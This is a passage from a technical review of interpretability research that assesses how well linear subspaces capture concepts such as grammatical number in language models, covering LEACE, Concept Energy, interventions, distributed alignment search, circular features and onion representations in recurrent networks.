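A small invented model shows what these percentages can mean. Suppose that singular and plural are equally common, and that each part of the representation shifts the log-odds of plural against singular up or down by a fixed amount: 2.15 for the concept part and 1.74 for the remaining part. When both shifts are in the same direction, the model gives the favoured number a probability of 98%. When they are in opposite directions, the number favoured by the concept part gets a probability of only 60%. If the parts agree in 57% of real texts, the original representations carry 0.50 bits of information about number. After recombination, the concept part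 carries 0.26 bits and the remaining part 0.11, which match the ratios of 0.52 and 0.78 for GPT-2 large. The two parts together carry 0.44 bits, so about half of the shortfall comes from each term of the formula.

In this model, the erasure ratio is 0.78 even though the remaining part has about 80% as much influence as the concept part. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that 78% of the encoding lies on the line. Even a part with a large influence reveals little about the outcome on its own if the other part can outweigh it half of the time. Other arrangements would give the same ratios, so the example doesn't establish how GPT-2 large encodes number.

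We can still put a limit on how good the measured lines are. Under the counterfactual distribution, the information in the whole is at least the sum of the information in the parts. The concept part's share of the total is therefore at most its share of that sum. For verb number, this limit is 0.52/0.74, or about 70%, in GPT-2 large and about the same in Llama 2. The highest limit in the table is 80%, for food in Llama 2.

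The encapsulation ratio of 0.97 makes that last case look closer to perfect than it is. The remaining part has another 24% of the original information, so the parts add up to 1.21 times the original. Recombination must have raised the total by at least a fifth, and the line contains at most four fifths of that new total.

Ambiance in GPT-2 large is the opposite case. Its erasure ratio of 0.84 is the best in the table, but the line contains only 9% of the information, while the remaining part contains 16%. Someone who measured only erasure would rank this result first. In Llama 2, the lines for ambiance and noise also contain less information than the remaining part, and they are poor candidates under any interpretation.

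The word lists may partly explain the weak results on noise. The positive list includes both *lively* and *tranquil*, and the negative list includes both *deafening* and *silent*. Because each list mixes words for loud and quiet places, a single line may not separate the two lists well, even if the model represents loudness and approval cleanly.

Guerner and colleagues attribute the failure on French gender to the model, which is smaller than GPT-2 large and had less training data. In preliminary experiments, smaller English GPT-2 models also did notably worse than the large one on verb number. This makes the explanation plausible, but language, concept and model all differ between the French and English results, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

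### What the line contains besides the concept

In GPT-2 large, a single line for verb number has 13% as much information about the next word, beyond its number, as the whole representation does. In Llama 2, the figure is 22%. Guerner and colleagues infer that the features for the concept correlate strongly with other features. Correlation can't produce this result directly, because recombination makes the two parts independent, but it could do so indirectly, by tilting LEACE's line towards other features during fitting, as in the verb example. There may also be no direction that changes only number when the vocabulary is large, as discussed at the end of the previous section.

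The researchers describe the damage to other information as minimal for the grammatical concepts, where stability is between 0.95 and 1.05. The stability ratio overstates how much information is preserved, so it doesn't support this claim. In Llama 2, the concept part has 0.22 times the original information and the remaining part has 1.05 times, which add up to 1.27. If the parts are close to independent once the concept value is known, the recombined whole has at least 1.27 times the original information, and the remaining part has lost at least 17% of the whole's information. The researchers didn't report the recombined total, which would have settled whether the damage is minimal.

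The correlational column is harder to interpret. For the reviews, its values are mostly lower than the counterfactual ones, sometimes much lower (0.27 against 0.74 for food in GPT-2 large). Guerner and colleagues take this as a sign that correlated information remains outside the line, but that LEACE has found the concept's direction more accurately than a correlational analysis would suggest. However, an exact correlational ratio would be about 0 for almost any line, as the section on the counterfactual distribution explained, so the reported values must come from some approximation. One possibility is applying the softmax to Ph alone, with nothing added back, which would give nonzero values. The paper doesn't describe the calculation, so the gap between the two columns is only suggestive.

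### Why the criteria only scored the line

Guerner and colleagues found it intractable to search for the projection with the best counterfactual score, because even a sample of 1,000 texts requires a million softmax calculations for each candidate projection.

Using a much smaller sample makes the estimate too high as well as noisier. To estimate the information in a remaining part b, one averages the model's predictions over many concept parts and then takes a logarithm. With only a few concept parts, the average prediction is more confident than it should be. With only one concept part for each b, the calculation gives the information in the whole recombined representation instead of the information in b.

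The search may be easier for a two-valued concept at the last layer, because all concept parts then lie on one line. Fifty well-chosen points could stand in for 1,000 sampled concept parts, reducing a million calculations to 50,000. Repeating these at every step of an optimization would still take a lot of computation, and words with several tokens would add more. The researchers leave a tractable approximation to future work.

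The scores alone can't show why 22% of the information about verb number stays outside LEACE's line. The researchers name two possible causes. Correlated features in the labelled sentences may have tilted the line away from the best one, or the model may encode number non-linearly, in which case every line would leave some information out. Either would lower the encapsulation ratio. Searching for the best line would help to tell them apart. If another line scored close to 1, the problem would be LEACE's fit. If even the best line left out a fifth of the information, a single line would not be enough to capture number. The results so far show only that the best line scores at least as high as LEACE's.

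There are two other possible causes. The right complement may be oblique, as the previous section explained. The researchers also fitted LEACE to sentences written by people, but measured the line on text written by the model. Despite these gaps, the line for verb number was good enough to switch the form of the predicted verb, as the next section describes.

### Concept Energy: following a subspace through training

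The four criteria describe a trained model, while *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* tracks concept subspaces during training. It introduces Concept Energy, which measures how strongly the training loss responds to changes within a subspace.

The loss at a position in a text is the model's surprise at the next token. Its gradient g with respect to the representation h is a vector of d numbers that points in the direction in which a small change in h would raise the loss fastest. Let U be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept subspace. The share of the squared gradient inside the subspace is

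π = Σ ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ ‖g‖²

where both sums run over a sample of positions. A random subspace with k dimensions would have an average share of k/d. The measure compares the two on a logarithmic scale:

OE = log₂ [ π / (k/d) ]

An OE, or optimization engagement, of 1 means that the subspace has twice the share expected by chance. Concept Energy subtracts the same quantity for a control probe, trained on random labels for each word type:

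CE = OE(real labels) − OE(random labels)

For example, the smaller of the study's two models has d = 1,024 and a 15-dimensional subspace for parts of speech, so the chance share is 1.5%. If the real subspace had 2.9% of the squared gradient and the control had 2.1%, their OE values would be about 1 and 0.5, and Concept Energy would be about 0.5.

The verb example shows how this differs from the amount of information in the representation. At the last layer, the gradient is the average of the output vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the output vector of the word that actually follows. Suppose *walk* follows *The kids*. Early in training, the model may have h = (1, 0), which favours the right verb but neither singular nor plural. The gradient is then (−0.24, −1), and 95% of its squared length lies along the number axis. Once the model has learned to produce h = (1, 2), the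 gradient is (−0.24, −0.04), and that share drops to 2%. The representation now contains more information about number, but moving it further along the number axis would barely reduce the loss.

The study used Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, language models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved throughout training. The researchers examined 19 of these checkpoints, from step 1 to step 143,000, with the step number roughly doubling each time. At every layer of each checkpoint, they trained linear probes for 12 concepts and took the subspace spanned by each probe's weights. Five concepts were word statistics, such as how common a token is; four were grammatical, such as part of speech; and three concerned meaning, such as whether a name refers to a person, an organization or a place.

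From step 64 onwards, Concept Energy was positive in 87% of the combinations of concept, layer and checkpoint in Pythia-410M and 90% in Pythia-1B, up from 55% and 59% in the first 32 steps. The gradients therefore concentrated more in these subspaces than in those of the control probes.

The researchers then compared the time of the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the time of the steepest rise in decodability, which is the real probe's score minus the control probe's. The peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of 12 in Pythia-1B. This result depends on which event in Concept Energy is used. The table gives the number of concepts for which each event came before, at about the same time as, and after the steepest rise in decodability.

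| Event in Concept Energy | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest point | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the accumulated total | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The first peak is a reasonable choice for a hypothesis about when the loss begins to act on a concept, and the researchers screened out very small peaks. But this choice biases the date early when a curve has several peaks, as about 45% of the curves for individual layers did. Part of speech was the only concept with exactly one peak in every layer of both models. It was also the exception to the main result: the two events coincided in Pythia-410M, and the peak came slightly later in Pythia-1B. The ordering is therefore a tendency that needs confirmation on other models.

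Grammatical number does not follow the pattern clearly either. In a separate test on Pythia-410M, a probe predicted the number of the next verb in sentences where a noun of the opposite number stands between subject and verb. The researchers took these sentences from the same 2016 collection that Guerner and colleagues used. Decodability rose most steeply around step 297 and Concept Energy peaked around step 357, but the checkpoints are too widely spaced to show which came first. The model's accuracy on a separate test of agreement rose most steeply much later, around step 1,414.

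The probe's steep early rise in accuracy may reflect information about single words more than the ability to connect a verb with a distant subject, which may explain part of this delay. A classifier given only the last token before the verb was right in 84.7% of cases, compared with 66.9% for always giving the more common answer. The probe reached 93% only after about 1,000 steps.

Concept Energy adds to the four criteria a test of whether the loss is sensitive to a subspace. The test works at any layer because the gradient depends on everything the network computes afterwards. It also avoids the pairing of representations that makes the criteria require so much computation. One could calculate it for a LEACE line as easily as for a probe's weights.

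Concept Energy can't replace the criteria, because it doesn't measure whether the subspace contains all the information about the concept or whether the complement contains any. If a correlated feature tilts the probe, the resulting subspace can have high Concept Energy because the loss is sensitive to that feature. The researchers warn that the measure is not evidence that a model uses a concept, and that probe-defined subspaces can include correlated features and miss non-linear structure. Since they take the gradient of the loss for the next token only, Concept Energy, like containment and stability, misses information at a position that matters only for later words.

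## Changing the model's output through the subspace

If a line in the representation space holds a model's encoding of grammatical number, then replacing the part of a representation along that line should switch the verb from plural to singular and leave the rest of the prediction alone. Guerner and colleagues carry out the replacement in four steps:

1. Compute the representation h of the current text and keep its remaining part, b = Ph.
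2. Collect other texts whose next word has the wanted value c, and take the concept part (I − P)g of each one's representation g.
3. Add each of these concept parts to b and apply the model's softmax.
4. Average the resulting predictions.

As a formula, this is

p(x | b, do(C = c)) = Σ p(g | c) · p(x | b + (I − P)g)

where the sum runs over the representations g, and p(g | c) is the frequency of g among texts with the value c. The notation do(C = c) comes from causal inference and marks a value that someone sets instead of observing it. The formula differs from the counterfactual prediction q(x | b) only in the choice of texts that supply the concept parts. For q they can be any texts, and here they must have the wanted value.

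In the two-dimensional example from the first section, *The kids* has the representation (1, 2) and the remaining part (1, 0). Suppose we want a singular verb and take the concept parts from two equally common texts, *The dog* with (0, −2) and *My neighbour* with (0, −1).

| Next word | Original | Concept part of *The dog* | Concept part of *My neighbour* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 0.865 | 0.016 | 0.105 | 0.06 |
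| walks | 0.016 | 0.865 | 0.776 | 0.82 |
| go | 0.117 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| goes | 0.002 | 0.117 | 0.105 | 0.11 |

The intervention raises the total probability of singular forms from 2% to 93%, while the combined probability of the two forms of *walk* remains 88%. The model now assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical *The kids walks* than to *The kids walk*, because the intervention overrides the grammatical number that the text requires.

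### The concept as a hidden cause

In an ordinary language model, the text determines h, and h determines the probabilities of the next word. The concept value is only a label for the word that comes out, so changing it can't affect anything. Guerner and colleagues give the intervention a causal meaning by proposing a different graph, in which the concept value is a hidden variable set before the model picks a word. The text makes some concept values more likely but doesn't fully determine which one occurs. The concept value determines the concept part of h, the text determines the remaining part, and the two parts together determine the probabilities of the next word.

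The text influences both the concept value and the remaining part, which makes them correlated. In causal inference, this connection is called a backdoor path. Setting the value by hand removes the text's influence on it and closes the path, which justifies pairing the concept part from one text with the remaining part from another. Guerner and colleagues concede that representations in most language models have no random element, but they consider this difference minor.

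They then prove that an intervention in this graph produces a distribution that meets all four criteria, at any tolerance. With a for the concept part, the distribution is

p(x, a, b, c) = p(x | a, b) · p(a | c) · p(b) · p(c)

The proof rests on two properties: b is independent of a and c, and c determines a.

- Erasure holds because b is independent of c.
- Encapsulation holds because b is independent of a and c together, so adding b to a reveals nothing more about c.
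- Containment holds because a is constant once c is known, and a constant can't reveal anything about the next word.
- Stability holds because adding that constant to b doesn't help to predict the word either.

The intervention guarantees the first property, but the second is unrealistic because texts with the same value can have different concept parts. For example, *The dog* and *My neighbour* have different concept parts although both take a singular verb. The formula averages over texts to account for this variation. If plural texts vary in the same way, containment in the example is 0.03 bits instead of 0, because the weaker concept part leaves a plural verb more likely.

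C also has a different meaning in the theorem. It is the value that someone sets, whereas in the earlier definitions it was the value of the word the model writes. The proof doesn't require the two to match. For example, suppose the concept part lies on a line perpendicular to every output vector and records the value. All four criteria then hold in the theorem's sense, but setting the value doesn't change any word's probability.

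Guerner and colleagues conclude from the theorem only that their graph is consistent with their criteria. The theorem doesn't establish that any model contains a subspace that behaves as the graph requires, because the proof assumes that behaviour, which only an experiment on a model can test.

### Replacing the concept part or reweighting the words

Controlled generation is also possible without a concept subspace. Guerner and colleagues compare their intervention with Yang and Klein's 2021 method, which trains a classifier to predict the concept value and then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of words that fit the wanted value. With a perfect classifier, this method would rule out *walk* and *go* after *The kids*, giving *walks* a probability of 88% and *goes* 12%. The intervention gives them 82% and 11%, which leaves 7% for other words.

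However, the classifier operates outside the language model. It could favour singular verbs just as well if the model encoded number along a curve, or in some other subspace. Guerner and colleagues note that Yang and Klein's set-up has no causal path from the concept value to the next word. Guerner and colleagues' own intervention has to act through the model's softmax, so it fails if the concept part has too little influence on the word scores. This makes it less reliable for controlling output but more useful as a test of the subspace.

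### Results on grammar and on restaurant reviews

Guerner and colleagues tested the intervention by comparing the probabilities the model gave to two forms of a word in each context, the one in the original sentence and its counterpart with the other concept value. The intervention succeeded if the form with the requested value got the higher probability, whether or not it fit the text. For English verb number, the success rate in both GPT-2 large and Llama 2 7B almost matched the model's accuracy at picking the correct form without the intervention.

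The intervention failed for French gender. Erasing gender did not significantly reduce the French model's accuracy, and the intervention scored lower than erasure. Erasing number did lower accuracy in English plural contexts, which would be expected if most of the concept parts in the average come from singular texts and pull the prediction towards the singular.

The English result has two limitations. First, the success rate combines contexts that already have the requested number with contexts that don't. If 70% of contexts are singular, a request for the singular succeeds in 70% of them without any intervention. A rate close to the original accuracy rules out this explanation, but a separate rate for contexts where the number had to change would be more informative. Second, the forced choice compares only the two forms, so it wouldn't detect an intervention that made an unrelated word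 the most likely one.

The second experiment used the CEBaB benchmark, in which people edited restaurant reviews to change the opinion on one aspect, such as the food. The edits show how much a sentiment classifier's prediction actually changes with that aspect, and a method that alters representations should predict the same change. The table gives errors for classifiers that rate reviews from one to five stars. "Direction" is a cosine error that ignores the size of the change, and "size" compares only the sizes of the predicted and actual changes. "Erase" means removing the concept part, and "replace" means the intervention above.

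| Classifier | Error | INLP, erase | INLP, replace | LEACE, erase | LEACE, replace | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Direction | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| | Size | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa | Direction | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| | Size | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 | Direction | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| | Size | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

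Replacing the concept part worked better than erasing it in BERT and RoBERTa, which makes sense because the human editors also replaced one opinion with another. In GPT-2, neither approach predicted the direction of the change, and replacement estimated its size slightly less accurately than erasure. The best other method estimated the size more accurately than either approach for all three classifiers. These models date from 2018 and 2019, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

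### Why an imperfect line was enough

For grammatical number in English, the line LEACE found contained only a little over half of the information about the concept, yet controlling the model's output through it nearly always worked. Guerner and colleagues conclude that control doesn't require the exact concept direction, as long as the concept part contains a significant share of the information.

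A forced choice depends on which part of the representation has more influence, not on how much information each part has. In the invented model from the previous section, the concept part has somewhat more influence than the remaining part. Inserting a concept part that favours the plural therefore makes the plural form more likely than the singular, even when the remaining part favours the singular. This counts as a full success in a forced choice, although the plural form's probability is only 60%.

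In that invented model, about 18% of the plural texts have a concept part that favours the singular. Including them in the average lowers the probability to just under 50%, so the intervention narrowly fails. The high success rates in GPT-2 large and Llama 2 suggest that their lines outweigh the rest of the representation by a wider margin than in the invented model.

The measured ratios fit this explanation. For English number in GPT-2 large, the line held more than twice as much information about the concept as its complement. For French gender, where control failed, it held less than its complement. Two concepts are too few to establish a rule, but the comparison suggests that control works when the line holds more of the information than its complement. That is enough for a researcher who only wants to switch verb forms, but showing that the line holds all the information about number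 also requires the four criteria.

### Subspaces learned from their effects

If successful control is the aim, one can also search for the subspace that gives the most control. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method for this, distributed alignment search (DAS). It takes pairs of inputs, a base and a source, and replaces part of the base's representation with the corresponding part of the source's:

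Ph(base) + (I − P)h(source)

This is the intervention above, with the replacement taken from a single source text. Lee and colleagues describe it as rotating the space and then swapping some of the rotated coordinates, which is equivalent. DAS adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the model's output after the swap is what it should be with the source text's concept value. For grammatical number, one would run the model on *The kids*, swap in those coordinates from *The dog*, and train the rotation to make *walks* more likely than *walk*.

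The researcher chooses the size of the subspace in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the manual search over sizes with a learned mask that marks how much of the rotated space to swap. The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes as the agreement between the network's outputs and those of a simple hypothesized algorithm when both undergo the same intervention.

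LEACE selects a subspace based on how representations vary with labels, while DAS selects one based on how swaps affect the output. LEACE would therefore pick up a concept that the model records but never uses, whereas DAS would have no training signal for finding it. However, high accuracy after a swap doesn't identify what the swapped subspace represents. In one of the two original experiments, DAS found a perfect alignment for lexical entailment, the relation between words such as *dog* and *animal*. Closer study showed that the subspace could be broken down into representations of the individual words. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so a network with no separate representation of entailment in that subspace could also have produced the perfect score.

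### The dormant-pathway objection

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised the more serious problem that a swap can produce the intended output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The third neuron therefore carries x to the output. The first neuron is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0.

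Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Line along which to swap | Hidden values after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal of the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Swapping along the diagonal works as well as swapping the third neuron, which carries the number. The two inputs differ in the first neuron, and the diagonal transfers half of that difference to the second neuron, which then changes the output. On real inputs, the second neuron never changes the output. A search that scores directions only by their effect on the output can't distinguish the diagonal from the third neuron.

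Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to*, where the right answer is *Mary*. Earlier work had shown that some attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and later heads use this to copy the other name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions that carry this position information between the two groups of heads. One was in the residual stream. The other was in the hidden neurons of an MLP (a small network within one layer) that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task.

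They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means the preference is gone on average, and above 100% the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's hidden neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
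| The part that doesn't | 0% | 0% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Makelov and colleagues found that swapping all of the MLP's neurons slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but swapping one learned direction among them eliminated almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part, even though that part does nothing alone. The direction in the residual stream, however, still had an effect of 127.5% without its disconnected part, and further experiments on the model's mechanism supported this direction.

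MLPs are especially prone to this problem because they have many disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 output dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues mention that the MLP may instead really contain two representations of position that normally cancel out. They find this implausible because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a model would need such a pair.

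Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The toy network lends some support to the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden coordinates can make the diagonal the direction that carries the number, and make one of the other two directions disconnected and the other dormant, without changing the function the network computes. They respond that in a real language model, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

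The second objection doesn't explain the −8%, because that measurement involves no learned direction. The measurement is good evidence that this MLP does not normally pass on the position information. However, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that even the validated direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than swapping the whole stream, so an effect larger than that of the whole state is not enough to identify a dormant pathway. Such an effect does show that the size of a learned direction's effect can't be taken as the size of the effect of the model's own variation there. The paper adds that a swap along one direction never moves a representation further than a full swap would, so checking the size of the change won't reveal the problem.

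Guerner and colleagues' intervention is less exposed to this objection than DAS because it acts on the last layer, where the output matrix has tens of thousands of rows and probably leaves few directions, if any, disconnected. LEACE also chooses its line from the difference between class means, and real representations don't differ along a dormant direction. In the toy network, all hidden states lie on the line through (1, 0, 1), so the class means of any two groups of inputs differ along that line, and swapping along it from 1 to 5 gives (5, 0, 5), a state the network produces without intervention. The remaining risk is that LEACE's line includes features correlated with the concept, in which case the swap changes them too.

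### How complete and how selective interventions are

A high success rate in a forced choice shows only that the concept changed. Canby and colleagues also measured the effect on the grammatical number of another noun in the sentence, using the completeness and selectivity scores introduced earlier. They compared six methods of changing or removing the subject's number in BERT's final layer.

INLP and R-LACE remove the concept. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves the representation across their boundaries, so that it encodes the opposite grammatical number. The three gradient-based methods, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, make small changes to the coordinates until a non-linear probe predicts the opposite number. The table gives each method's scores at its most reliable setting, where reliability is the harmonic mean of the other two scores.

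| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The most informative comparison is between AlterRep and INLP, which use the same classifiers and differ mainly in whether they reverse grammatical number or delete it. BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, but with AlterRep it nearly always chose the wrong one at most settings. Methods that affected BERT's choices more were also more reliable, mostly because they were more complete. An effect on the output is therefore weak evidence that an intervention left other properties alone.

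Canby and colleagues argue that removal scores badly because every subject is either singular or plural, so the probes that measure completeness have never seen a representation without number. Their definition of completeness may also make removal look worse than it is, because it requires the probe to give singular and plural equal probability after removal. If the probe confidently answers "singular" for every erased representation, removal gets a completeness of 0, even though the answers contain no information about the original number. The low scores therefore don't show that INLP and R-LACE left the concept in place, but they are a reason to prefer replacement for studying what a model uses.

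Results on the last layer may not carry over to earlier ones. The gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, which suggests that grammatical number may be encoded less linearly in the earlier layers. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same three scores to two models newer than BERT, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Pythia-70M. It reports perfect completeness for a new method, HDMI, and higher reliability than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on most of the agreement tests, although FGSM was more selective on one of them.

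### One map for erasure and replacement

Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, treats erasure and replacement as two uses of the same map. For each concept value i, the method fits an invertible map fᵢ that sends the representations with that value to a distribution shared by all values. The result, fᵢ(h), no longer reveals the value, so the map erases the concept. Applying the inverse map for another value j then gives a counterfactual representation:

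h′ = fⱼ⁻¹(fᵢ(h))

A text and its counterfactual have the same erased representation, as do two representations that differ only in their concept part when they are projected to Ph. But projection also deletes differences among texts with the same concept value, while MUtE keeps them. Suppose plural texts have an average vertical coordinate of 1.5 and singular texts −1.5, with the same spread. The simplest erasure map subtracts the plural average from *The kids*, moving it from (1, 2) to (1, 0.5). Adding the singular average then gives its singular counterpart, (1, −1). Projection sends *The kids* to (1, 0), which removes the information that it was more clearly plural than the average plural text.

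The method relies on a classifier to determine each representation's concept value and so which map to apply, which means a misclassified text moves the wrong way. Infinitely many maps meet the two requirements of matching the distributions and being invertible. Saillenfest favours those that move a representation roughly along the difference between the class means. The fitting procedure alternates rotations with adjustments that give each coordinate a bell-shaped distribution within each class.

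In one experiment, Saillenfest changed the gender encoded in the embeddings of 628 short biographies and used another model to turn the edited embeddings back into text. The table gives the share of gendered words that matched the new gender, and BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a correctly edited biography. The last row shows how well the decoding works on the embedding of that correctly edited biography.

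| Method | Gendered words changed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Shift along the difference of class means | 0.46 | 61.0 |
| Linear optimal transport | 0.65 | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 0.85 | 32.9 |
| Linear approximation of MUtE | 0.92 | 31.2 |
| Embedding of the edited biography | 0.98 | 78.7 |

Saillenfest attributes the higher overlap of the first two methods to the fact that they change too little. That explains part of the difference, but the last row shows that overlap can stay high even when the embedding carries the new gender. MUtE evidently changes more than gender. In one of the published examples, changing *he* to *she* also changed a college's location from Pennsylvania to South Carolina. In Canby and colleagues' terms, MUtE traded selectivity for completeness.

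The linear approximation changed more of the gendered words than the original non-linear maps, with almost the same overlap. For gender in these embeddings, a better linear map was enough to change most of the words, though it did not preserve the rest of the text. The weak results of the simpler methods therefore don't show that the swap needs a non-linear map.

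## Telling a non-linear encoding from a badly found subspace

In GPT-2 large, LEACE's line left 22% of the information about verb number in its complement. Either another line would have done better, or no line can hold everything the model encodes about number. The four criteria can't distinguish these explanations, because they score one candidate subspace at a time. Three invented examples show how a concept can fail to fit on a line.

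### Encodings that no single line captures

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at the rightmost point. If the days are equally common, their entropy is 2.81 bits. The horizontal coordinate supplies only 1.95 of those bits, because Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. Projecting the days onto a tilted line can give all seven different values, but the closest two are then at most 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 for neighbours on the circle, so a little noise would mix them up. The plane of the circle contains all the information. Guerner and colleagues allow a concept with seven values up to six dimensions, so the circle contradicts the slogan that every feature is a direction but is compatible with the linear subspace hypothesis.

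Suppose a middle layer encodes the verb in a vector's direction and grammatical number in its length. The vectors for four equally common verbs point right, left, up and down, with length 1 for singular forms and 2 for plural forms. Both the singular and plural classes have their mean at the origin, so mean projection and LEACE remove nothing. No line works as the concept subspace, because doubling a vector's length doubles its coordinates along every line, including the one perpendicular to the candidate. The whole plane contains all the information about number, but it also contains 2 bits about the verb, so it fails containment and stability. This encoding contradicts any useful form of the subspace hypothesis. The last layer couldn't encode number this way, because doubling h there doubles every word's score, which never changes which of two words is more likely.

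A concept can also depend on a combination of two features. For example, one coordinate might hold the grammatical number of the subject and another that of the verb, while the concept is whether the two agree. This is another exclusive-or, so agreement has no line even though each feature does. That may only mean that the model hasn't computed agreement yet, and a later layer could give it a line.

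### Days and months on circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles like the one above in trained language models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to write each representation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, then looked for groups that form an irreducible feature, meaning that no rotation splits it into two independent parts or into two parts that never occur together. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle, and all three ranked among the 28 most irreducible of 1,000 groups. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

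To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as *Two days from Monday is*. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a circle in the representations doesn't by itself show that a model can calculate with it.

In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues then fitted a linear map from the representation of the day or month to a circle. They replaced the circle coordinates with those of another day or month and set the rest of the representation to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer did. The experiment is good evidence that the plane is sufficient, but it can't show that the complement contains nothing about the day or month,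 because averaging also removes any second copy there. They chose averaging because such copies could have interfered with the result.

Lee and colleagues count these circles as counterexamples to linearity. Engels and colleagues say in a footnote that they consider the features linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in that they need more than one dimension. The circles are linear by the definitions used here.

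Engels and colleagues also noticed that *very early on Monday* shifts the representation towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day's representation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as *very rainy* did, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Shifting the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a shift of the same size outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

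Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. This fits the subspace hypothesis, which Guerner and colleagues define for concepts with a finite set of values. A good concept subspace should also contain little besides its concept, and 99.8% of the variation between clock times did lie outside the weekday plane.

### Layers in a recurrent network

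Better evidence against the subspace hypothesis comes from gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one item at a time and store all their memory of it in a single vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Every network learned the task, repeating 95% to 100% of sequences exactly.

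The smallest networks used the same directions for every position but scaled them differently. In a two-symbol example with invented numbers, A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1), and the network adds the first symbol at full size and the second at a tenth of that size.

| Sequence | Stored vector | First coordinate minus second |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) | 1.1 |
| AB | (1, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| BA | (0.1, 1) | −0.9 |
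| BB | (0, 1.1) | −1.1 |

The larger coordinate gives the first symbol. After producing that symbol, the network subtracts its contribution from the vector, and the remainder gives the second. Both symbols move the vector along the same line, so no projection can remove one and keep the other. The second symbol alternates along that line (A, B, A, B), so no linear probe can read it. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

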